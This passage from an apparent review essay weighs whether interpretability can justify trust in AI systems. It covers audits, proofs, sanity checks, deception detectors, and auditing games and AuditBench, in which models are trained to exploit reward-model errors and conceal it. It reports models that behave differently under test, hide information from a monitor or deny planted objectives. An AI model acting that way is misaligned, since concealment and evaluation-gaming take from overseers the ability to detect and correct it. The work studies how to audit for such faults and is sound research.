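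In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offer a theory of why such reliance is reasonable for computer simulations that nobody can follow step by step. Their theory, computational reliabilism, holds that a person may justifiably believe a simulation's results if the process behind them produces true results most of the time. Evidence of this can come from checks on the program and its match with measurements, from tests of whether the results survive small changes, from the history of similar methods, and from expert knowledge. Under this theory, nobody needs to follow the whole computation, but someone has to understand enough to design good checks.

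*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a randomised Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. A health service could reasonably adopt the procedure on this record even if nobody knew which features of a scan the network uses. The evidence is weaker for letting the software read scans alone, because the trial tested radiologists working with it.

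### Where a record runs out

A track record is least useful when conditions change. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) give the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, the model classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook think ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this mistake. Highlighting the label as important would not have explained it either. Researchers who studied the model's internals found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

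In this case, testers can use knowledge of the mechanism to choose which images to try, then confirm the problem with a behavioural test. Shen could reply that anyone who thought of the label could have tested it with pen and paper. That's true, but someone has to think of it, and there are too many possible images to find it by trying them at random.

Rare failures cause a different difficulty. If a system fails on a fraction $p$ of cases, the chance that $n$ independent tests all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To bring that chance down to 5%, a tester needs roughly

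$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate with 95% confidence takes about three million tests without an error. About 53,000 women in the Swedish trial had AI-supported screening, so a fault that affected one woman in 100,000 would more likely than not have affected none of them. Missing such a fault may be tolerable in screening, since a rare fault does limited harm. It is less tolerable in a system that attackers can probe, because they can search for the rare input and use it repeatedly.

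More testing may not help if a system behaves differently under test. Some released models show evaluation awareness, which means they recognise when someone is testing them. Shen treats a model as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input. But signs of a test are part of the input, so a fixed function can behave well when those signs are present and badly when they are absent. Someone at level 2 would see only the good behaviour unless she could construct inputs that looked exactly like real use. Observing the system after release might reveal the bad behaviour, but possibly only after it had done serious harm.

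None of this shows that reliance always requires understanding. Missed cancers, for example, are common enough to count, and a health service can run another trial after a major software update. Kästner and Crook themselves say that mechanistic research may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high. But the replies do show that an excellent record can still be poor evidence about the cases that worry people most. An interpretability finding can then add evidence, though how much depends on the method that produced it.

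### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose an auditor searches a model's internals for a hidden fault, such as a secret phrase that makes it misbehave, and finds nothing. How reassuring this is depends on how often the audit would have found a fault that was there. Some invented numbers help. Let the chance of a fault before the audit be 5%, and suppose the audit raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. If $d$ is the detection rate, the share of faulty models on which the audit raises an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a model is faulty after a clean result:

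$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.05\,(1-d)}{0.05\,(1-d) + 0.95 \times 0.90}$$

If 500 of 10,000 models are faulty, the audit clears 8,550 of the 9,500 sound ones, whatever its detection rate.

| Detection rate | Faulty models cleared | Chance of a fault after a clean result | Chance of a fault after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 450 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 250 | 2.8% | 20.8% |
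| 95% | 25 | 0.3% | 33.3% |

With a detection rate of 10%, the audit raises alarms on faulty and sound models equally often, so its result doesn't help distinguish them. In all three cases, a developer could announce that experts had looked inside the model and found nothing. That announcement is weak evidence without a detection rate, which researchers try to measure by planting faults in models.

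The last column qualifies Shen's point about bad news, because even with the best of these audits, two out of three alarms are false. An alarm is a reason to run a follow-up experiment, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the side markers on X-rays, and the bad news becomes convincing when that experiment confirms it.

The chance of a fault after a clean audit also depends on the chance before it. If that were 50%, perhaps because an earlier version of the model had a fault, a clean result from the best audit would lower it to about 5%.

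Auditors may try to gain confidence by using several tools. If two tools each detect half of all faults and make their errors independently, two clean results lower the chance of a fault from 5% to about 1.6%. But if both tools depend on the same dictionary of features and the fault has no entry in it, both will miss it. If the second tool always gives the same answer as the first, the chance stays at 2.8%, where the first clean result left it. If the second tool catches only 15% of the faults that the first missed, and raises false alarms on 10% of the sound models that the first cleared, the chance falls only to 2.7%. The useful measure of a second tool is therefore how often it catches faults that the first one missed, and its overall detection rate can be a poor guide to that.

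Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that high accuracy and a clear explanation together aren't sufficient for trust, because trusting a system involves deciding to act on its output. That decision also depends on people's goals, their resources and how much risk they will accept. A remaining risk of 0.3% might therefore be fine for a program that sorts photographs but alarming for one that controls a power station.

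### The objection that large models won't fit into an explanation

The Bayesian example assumes that an audit could have a high detection rate. Some critics doubt that anyone can ever understand a large model well enough for this. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) bases this doubt on compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If so short an explanation captured the model, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place. The essay quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, researchers would have solved the problem long ago.

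A short explanation also has to leave things out, and it tends to leave out exceptions. The essay argues that much of a model's complexity exists to handle these exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases.

Kästner and Crook reply that researchers don't need to explain every parameter. Patterns recur across a network, and some are much simpler than the parameters that implement them. Olah and colleagues traced how early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 detect curves. The circuit involves about 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. They tested their description by setting the weights of a new network by hand to follow it. The new network responded to images much as the original circuit did, which would have been unlikely if the description were badly wrong.

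Páez argues more generally that scientists gain understanding from models and idealisations that are literally false, so an explanation of an AI system might also be useful without matching it in every detail. Many practical questions are also narrow, such as "Does this network use the side markers?", which has a one-word answer however large the network is.

These replies work well for specific questions, but less well for the claim that a model has no dangerous fault of any kind. An idealisation can be useful because it ignores exceptions, but a dangerous fault may be one of those exceptions. The objection therefore gives good reason to doubt general reassurance, though interpretability could still find particular problems. The objection is also narrower than the essay's title suggests, because the AI Frontiers essay favours a "top-down" approach that studies patterns of activity across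 many neurons, and Kästner and Crook count this approach as mechanistic interpretability.

Understanding that an expert has may still never reach the user. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* models explanation as a search in which the explainer tries one concept after another until she finds one that the listener already knows. If she has $N_R$ concepts and the listener shares $N_K$ of them, the expected number of attempts is

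$$\frac{N_R}{N_K + 1}$$

If 9 of 1,000 concepts are shared, the search takes 100 attempts on average, compared with 10 if 99 are shared. Each failure is evidence that the two share less than they hoped, so they may sensibly give up before finding a connection that exists. If justified reliance required having received a successful explanation, hardly any patient could justifiably rely on modern medicine. Kästner and Crook suggest that lay people's trust in technology often depends on a belief that someone understands it deeply.

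### Proof as the limiting case

A mathematical proof about a network would be better than any probability, and it would also address the worry about compression, because a proof has to account for whatever an explanation leaves out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a very small problem. They trained 151 networks to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had a single layer and used only attention, the operation that sets how much each part of a language model's input counts. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

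The researchers first worked out how the networks do it. A network pays far more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies the number it attends to most. They used this interpretation to write proofs in two parts. One part is a program that takes a network's weights and calculates a minimum accuracy. The other is a mathematical argument that the result can't exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A proof is compact if a computer can run the program cheaply. Of the 102 strategies they tried, three show the pattern:

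| Proof | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism; runs every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Cubic | The network's division into separate paths | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | The whole interpretation | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The cubic proof saves work because the researchers showed that if a network is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on the more complicated ones. The sub-cubic proof goes further and replaces some of the network's calculations with the simple rule about size. Wherever the rule is inexact, the proof has to assume the worst case, so it guarantees only 70.2% accuracy for networks that are almost always right. Among proofs of similar length, those built on a more faithful interpretation tended to guarantee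 more.

The brute-force proof gives the best guarantee and requires no understanding, since it is a complete record of what the model does on every input. That supports Shen, but only where running every input is feasible. Gross told Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that checking every input takes about a minute when each input has four numbers, but would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4 when each has twenty. Understanding becomes valuable when a complete record isn't feasible, because it lets people draw conclusions about inputs that nobody has run.

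Gross also told Filan that the project began as a search for proofs and turned into a way to measure explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this measure for grading any mechanistic explanation, since a good one should allow a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. A poor explanation is unlikely to score well. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticises an earlier account of a network that adds numbers as on a clock face, because part of it only listed the network's response to every input, which is accurate but doesn't compress anything.

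The main obstacle to longer proofs is noise, the many small effects in a network that the interpretation doesn't explain and that mostly cancel out in practice. Unless researchers can explain why they cancel, a proof must allow for the possibility that they all add up. Gross and colleagues found that this could make the estimated error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, leaving a proof that guarantees almost nothing. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes progress on such estimates for networks with random weights, but trained networks remain an open problem.

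Other researchers prove narrower things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, study circuits, small parts of a network that supposedly drive a behaviour. For several image networks, they prove that a circuit $C$ gives nearly the same output as the whole network $G$ on every image close to a chosen image $x$:

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x$$

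Their software joins the circuit and the network to a shared input and searches for an image on which the two differ by more than $\delta$. If it proves that none exists, the claim holds for infinitely many images, including ones nobody has tested. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes similar checks for the kind of network behind language models. A solver either confirms that a circuit makes the same decisions as a simple program on every input in a stated set, or returns a counterexample.

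Such a match does not prove that researchers have found the network's real mechanism. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, whose output always equals $x_2$. One of its parts passes on $x_2$. Two other parts together also produce $x_2$, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 otherwise. Either circuit matches the network perfectly. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) makes the same general point and adds that compact proofs and verified circuits still work only on small models.

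Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend formal guarantees to parts of language models. They examine sparse autoencoders and similar networks, which researchers interpret in place of the model itself. In one example, slightly rewording a sentence about cultivating a pathogen changed its most active features to ones describing workplace culture. Ladner and Althoff enclosed the possible synonyms of each word in a continuous region and calculated the largest mismatch between these networks and the model within it. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, retraining the autoencoder at one layer to reduce this maximum mismatch lowered it by about 90%. Even so, they could prove stability under rewording for only two or three of the 20 most active features. They think the model itself is partly responsible, since swapping a single word for a synonym changed its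 prediction of the next word 21% of the time. Their software can't yet handle a whole language model, so they analyzed each layer separately.

However far these methods scale, a proof will cover only a mathematically defined property over specified inputs. The theorems of Gross and colleagues concern average accuracy on four numbers, with every combination equally likely, and don't extend to five. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on nearly 790,000 inputs, which might be the ones that matter most. When Filan raised this problem, Gross answered that the same strategy can give extra weight to dangerous inputs or limit how many there are, but that the guarantees might be much weaker.

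For a task like reading X-rays, the definition is the harder part. Nobody can define pneumonia in terms of pixels, which is one reason to train a network for the job, and nobody can list the images that next year's X-ray machines will produce. Even if a researcher proved that slightly brightening a particular scan never changes the network's diagnosis, the diagnosis could still be wrong.

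## Tests of whether interpretability tools report what the model does

Most interpretability findings come from a tool, such as a heat map or a sparse autoencoder, rather than a proof, and the tool can be wrong. Neuroscientists demonstrated this kind of error in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the photographs, because a standard analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several AI interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks that have never been trained.

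Researchers can check a tool by running it on such a network, repeating the analysis on other data, changing the supposed cause inside the network, or comparing the tool with a simpler one.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the heat maps that people use to explain image classifiers. The simplest is the gradient:

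$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Here $S$ is the network's score for a class, such as "bird", and the map shows how much a slight change to each pixel of the image $x$ would change that score. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative values while working backwards through the network.

The researchers replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and redrew the maps at each step. By the end a network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that depended on that learning should have looked very different. Gradient maps changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, a method closely related to the one behind the heat map in *CheXNet*. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed.

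In a second test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks had not learned what makes a handwritten zero a zero, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a network. The outline of a bird looks like a good reason for answering "bird", and an outline of the ribs and lungs on an X-ray would look just as sensible, whatever the network was doing. Two other methods could mislead even careful viewers. People could still make out the bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, although the pattern of pixels counting for and against the answer was no longer related to the original.

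A method that fails the test may still be useful for some purposes. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version of the test with several objects in each image, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version because its maps highlighted the right object and looked unlike those from a random network. Passing is also weak evidence, since it shows only that a map depends on the learned weights in some way. The map could still be wrong about which pixels mattered.

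In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) gave sparse autoencoders the same kind of test. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia family of language models and on copies with random weights. Another language model then described a sample of the dictionary entries and tried to use each description to pick out the words that activated the entry. In many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. Scores fell to roughly chance in a control condition where each word got a new random code every time it appeared, so the scoring method itself was not broken.

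A random network still passes along information about which word it received, so its entries can respond to a single word, such as "Tuesday", which makes them easy to describe. At later layers, entries in the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as entries for abstract concepts would, while those in the random copies still responded to only one word or a few. The usual scores don't capture this difference, so a high score doesn't show that an entry reflects anything the model learned.

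Another common measure is how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds the activations. In 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this measure on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

### Illusions about neurons and directions

To find out what a neuron does, researchers often collect the sentences that activate it most and look for a common theme. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes how this went wrong with an early language model. In one collection of text, a neuron seemed to stand for a single simple concept, but in another collection the pattern was different. Each collection covered only a narrow range of possible English sentences. The paper recommends repeating the analysis on several datasets.

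Changing the supposed cause is usually stronger evidence than looking for themes. In activation patching, researchers run a network on one input but copy in part of its activations from a run on another. If the output shifts towards the second input, the copied part seems to carry the relevant information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a tiny network to show how this inference can fail. A network of that kind receives a number $x$ and computes:

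$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first value has no connection to the output and the second is always zero, so normally only the third affects the output. Suppose researchers patch the direction that points equally along $h_1$ and $h_2$. When $x$ is 1, the internal values are (1, 0, 1). Copying in that direction from a run where $x$ is 5 changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The patch produces the correct output for $x = 5$ without changing $h_3$, because it makes $h_2$ nonzero and so activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

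This can happen in real language models too. In one task, a model had to choose which of two names correctly completed a sentence. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that patching a single direction in one layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer did not reduce it at all.

Researchers can detect the illusion by removing the part of the direction that has no path to the output and patching what remains. If the effect persists, it is probably genuine. In the tiny network, only $h_2$ would remain, and patching it would have no effect because it would replace one zero with another. Some researchers reply that effects produced through dormant pathways can still be meaningful. Like the amplified Golden Gate Bridge feature, they at least show what a network can be made to do. Keeping the change small does not fully prevent the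 illusion, because *Whose Effect Is It?* finds that a patch can activate a dormant pathway without exceeding the normal size of activations.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

A tool may find something real and still be less useful than a simpler one. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2. They hoped that a detector built from a few meaningful dictionary entries would work better on unfamiliar requests than an ordinary probe, which uses the whole activation and might pick up accidental patterns. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including some disguised in ways that had not appeared in training.

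The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single dictionary entry could fit even the training data. Detectors that used about 20 entries did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Without the probe for comparison, the 20-entry detector might have looked like a success. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as one of its tools.

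These results are stronger evidence about how useful the tools are than about what is inside Gemma 2. The team points out that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. In that case, there was none for the autoencoder to find, and the probe had usefully combined other concepts.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended with brackets. That difference could have misled a detector, much as side markers misled the X-ray networks. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods were about as good at spotting such problems.

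### Deception detectors without an answer key

People can label a prompt as harmful or harmless fairly easily. Labelling deception is much harder, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). The paper is about strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. How reassuring a clean audit is depends on the detector's detection rate. To measure that rate, researchers need examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think such examples don't yet exist.

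It can be hard to tell whether a model's deceptive behaviour is a strategy or a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining works. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it when the final decisions favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. This might have been a strategy for hiding information from the monitor, or just a learned habit of tone. To find out, researchers would need to vary the model's representation of its reader and see whether its behaviour changes.

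Role-play makes labelling even harder. Developers train most chatbots to be honest, so researchers often get them to lie by placing them in a fictional scenario. The model may then be playing a character as instructed, without trying to deceive anyone. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its answers elsewhere can be honest in context.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several ways round these problems and find none sufficient alone. Researchers could look for statements the model believes to be false, but they would need to know what it believes. They could take labels from the model's written reasoning, which works for current models but may not work for future ones. They could train models to deceive, much as models in test collections such as AuditBench are trained to have various hidden behaviours, but it would still be unclear whether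 the resulting deception was a strategy or a reflex. Detectors trained on simple cases may also work on sophisticated ones, but researchers would need some sophisticated cases to confirm this. For now, a high score on existing tests is mainly evidence that a detector can recognise role-play and trained reflexes.

### The case that neurons are readable

Many of the disappointing results concern intermediate tools that researchers use to study a network indirectly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly. A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is a "pole". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an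 OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes the change to better tools and more modern models.

The figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and raters could reasonably disagree about whether that is one job or several. For this reason, Cammarata treats the figure as a rough guide.

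His colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire ran more demanding tests on a related model (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). They silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using the description alone, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, since even the vague description "ships" would separate most passages about the *Titanic* from random text. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

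Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, answer the objection that neurons respond to unrelated things by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". After switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, they conclude that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

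*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, extends Goodfire's silencing test to 23 open models. With the rise in error held at 2.9%, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grow, but the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A full account of how the model processes one word is therefore longer for larger models, even if each neuron is easy to read. Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the original aim was to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. Descriptions drawn from familiar text may not help with that, for much the same reason that the BERT neurons were misleading.

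Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare neurons with other tools in a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The neuron results make a particular finding, such as the one about "John", more believable, but they offer much less support for a claim that researchers have found everything important.

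### Which claims the tests support

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways an explanation can match a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over a stated set of data, to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. A complete table of sums would be only behaviourally faithful to the network that learned clock arithmetic, because the network computes its answers with Fourier transforms.

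On this account, each network has one ideal explanation, given by its own internal computation. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, observe that people can nearly always explain the same decision in several ways. Both views can be right, since a single computation can have many useful summaries. Anyone who calls a summary faithful therefore needs to say which parts of the computation it gets right.

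Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, an Oxford-led survey, propose judging mechanistic findings by five criteria:

- Attribution faithfulness: whether the importance a tool assigns to a part of the network matches the effect of changing that part.
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for.
- Stability: whether the finding survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the prompt or training the tool again from a different random start.
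- Causal validity: whether the parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and whether changing them leaves other behaviours alone.
- Human interpretability: whether people who see the explanation predict the model's behaviour better than people who don't.

The last criterion can't replace the others, because a clear explanation may be false. For example, natural language autoencoders describe activations in fluent sentences that sometimes contain false claims.

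Causal validity itself needs more than one test. If $M$ is the network's average performance on a behaviour and $S$ is the part under study, then

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without } S}}{M}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only } S}}{M}$$

Suppose a network has two parts that can each do the whole job. Removing either one doesn't change the output, so each scores 0 for necessity, but each scores 1 for sufficiency. A researcher who only tested the removal of single parts would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing both scores with those of randomly chosen parts of the same size.

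For the X-ray network, three claims of increasing strength would need different evidence:

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The activations carry information about the side marker | A probe predicts the marker on new images from several sources, and does better than the same probe on a randomised network |
| Cause | Information about the marker changes the diagnosis | Altering that information inside the network shifts the diagnosis more than altering random parts of the same size, and checks rule out a dormant pathway |
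| Completeness | The network uses nothing except signs of disease in the lungs | The parts that detect those signs preserve the network's performance when researchers disable everything else, on every kind of image it will meet |

Researchers can now often support claims of correlation and, with care, claims of cause, but claims of completeness are much harder to support. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that the parts outside it may handle unusual cases. A developer who says that a model has no dangerous mechanism is making a claim of completeness.

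## Experiments with models given hidden faults on purpose

Nobody has a complete list of any real model's faults, so a claim that a model has no dangerous mechanism is hard to check. Researchers can get around this by training a model to have a known flaw and not to confess it, then asking investigators who haven't been told what the flaw is to find it. The share of planted flaws that the investigators find is the nearest thing to a measured detection rate, which determines how reassuring it is when an audit finds nothing.

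### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit those mistakes. For the experiment, one group of researchers invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette.

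The group trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 mistakes as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, which it had only read about, so the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, not just 47 separate habits. At first the model readily admitted this objective when asked, so they also trained it never to admit it.

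Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how the first group had trained it. The teams had different levels of access to the model and its data, and one received no training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the odd behaviours. They asked for its root cause and for a list of other behaviours with the same cause.

The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. The key step was finding a small set of documents about reward models' mistakes. A team could then read the full list of mistakes or ask the model about them. Auditors also got hints from talking with the model, which rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they wrote the opening of a supposedly private note for it to continue, it sometimes added that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

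The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the sparse autoencoder features that the sentence activated, and found one for reward models' mistakes, which led it to the documents. Anthropic then entered the same sentence into an ordinary search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning and found the documents equally well. The team's success therefore may not show that it extracted hidden knowledge from the model.

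A follow-up gave stronger evidence that interpretability is useful. When the researchers searched the training data with one of the model's chocolate omelette recipes, they found only more recipes, which did not explain the chocolate. But some of the autoencoder features active while the model wrote such a recipe were about reward models' mistakes, and by switching these features on and off, the researchers showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

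Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the team without data may have failed for other reasons, such as a lack of skill. The planted fault was also unusually convenient because a small set of documents explained all of it, while a natural fault may have no such documents.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. Asking the original model to write the user's side of a conversation revealed something about reward models in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to complete a third-person description of itself did so in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the new version, which shows how much their success depends on the model's training in concealment.

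Looking inside the new model still gave a lead, an autoencoder feature that was active when the model exploited several of the mistakes and on the documents describing them. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who did not know the answer might have overlooked it. The researchers are unsure whether it would have helped.

### Automated auditors

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but AI agents can start afresh repeatedly. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools solved the same game 13% of the time. The agent tended to stick to an early hypothesis. When researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

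Pooling might have helped more, since ten independent runs would include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time. The runs probably made many of the same mistakes, or the pooling step often failed to select a correct answer. Both reported success rates may also overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers used this game to develop the agent as well as to test it.

Another of the company's agents held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours in test models. It did this by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to review.

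### AuditBench

A tool that works on one planted fault may fail on others, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 models covering 14 different behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, are obvious in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, a model may favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praise everything Anthropic's researchers do while treating other people normally.

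The team planted each behaviour in two ways. It trained some models on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which an AI had shown the behaviour, and others on 6,000 conversations, half demonstrating the behaviour and half ordinary chat. It then used two methods to train concealment. The weaker one had the model imitate conversations from which the team had removed a confession, and the stronger one also penalised the original confessions. The team made one model for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting and two kinds of concealment training, which gives the 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before concealment training, and on about 2% after the stronger kind.

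The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In its basic form it could only chat with the target. In 12 other configurations it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every target 16 times in each configuration, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

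The basic agent succeeded about 37% of the time in the results published in March 2026, and 35.5% in the revised paper. The best tools were black-box ones, which use only the target's inputs and outputs. Text completion, one such tool, gives the target the beginning of a plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. It did not help when the agent had to think of the texts itself, but success rose to 58.0% when a second AI model generated a wide range of them and collected the results. Similar support raised the success rate with two other black-box tools to over 50%.

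White-box tools, which look at or change a model's internals, did less well. The team tried sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words), and the logit lens, which shows what word the network would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. Their average effect depended on how the team had trained the target:

| How the behaviour was planted | Concealment training | Average change in success with a white-box tool |
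|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 percentage points |

The tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, and their most striking success was on one of these. In Sheshadri and colleagues' revised results, an agent with an activation oracle identified a hidden opposition to AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, while the basic agent did so in 1 of 16. They had first reported 88% and none. An oracle can evidently reveal something that ordinary conversation misses. But two of the supported black-box tools found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs, so this case doesn't show that anyone needed to look inside the model.

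On the hardest targets, which combined conversations with stronger concealment, the tools averaged a 22.2% success rate, and none beat the basic agent by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of target best resembles a future model with a real fault, and they warn that a benchmark built on only one kind could create false confidence.

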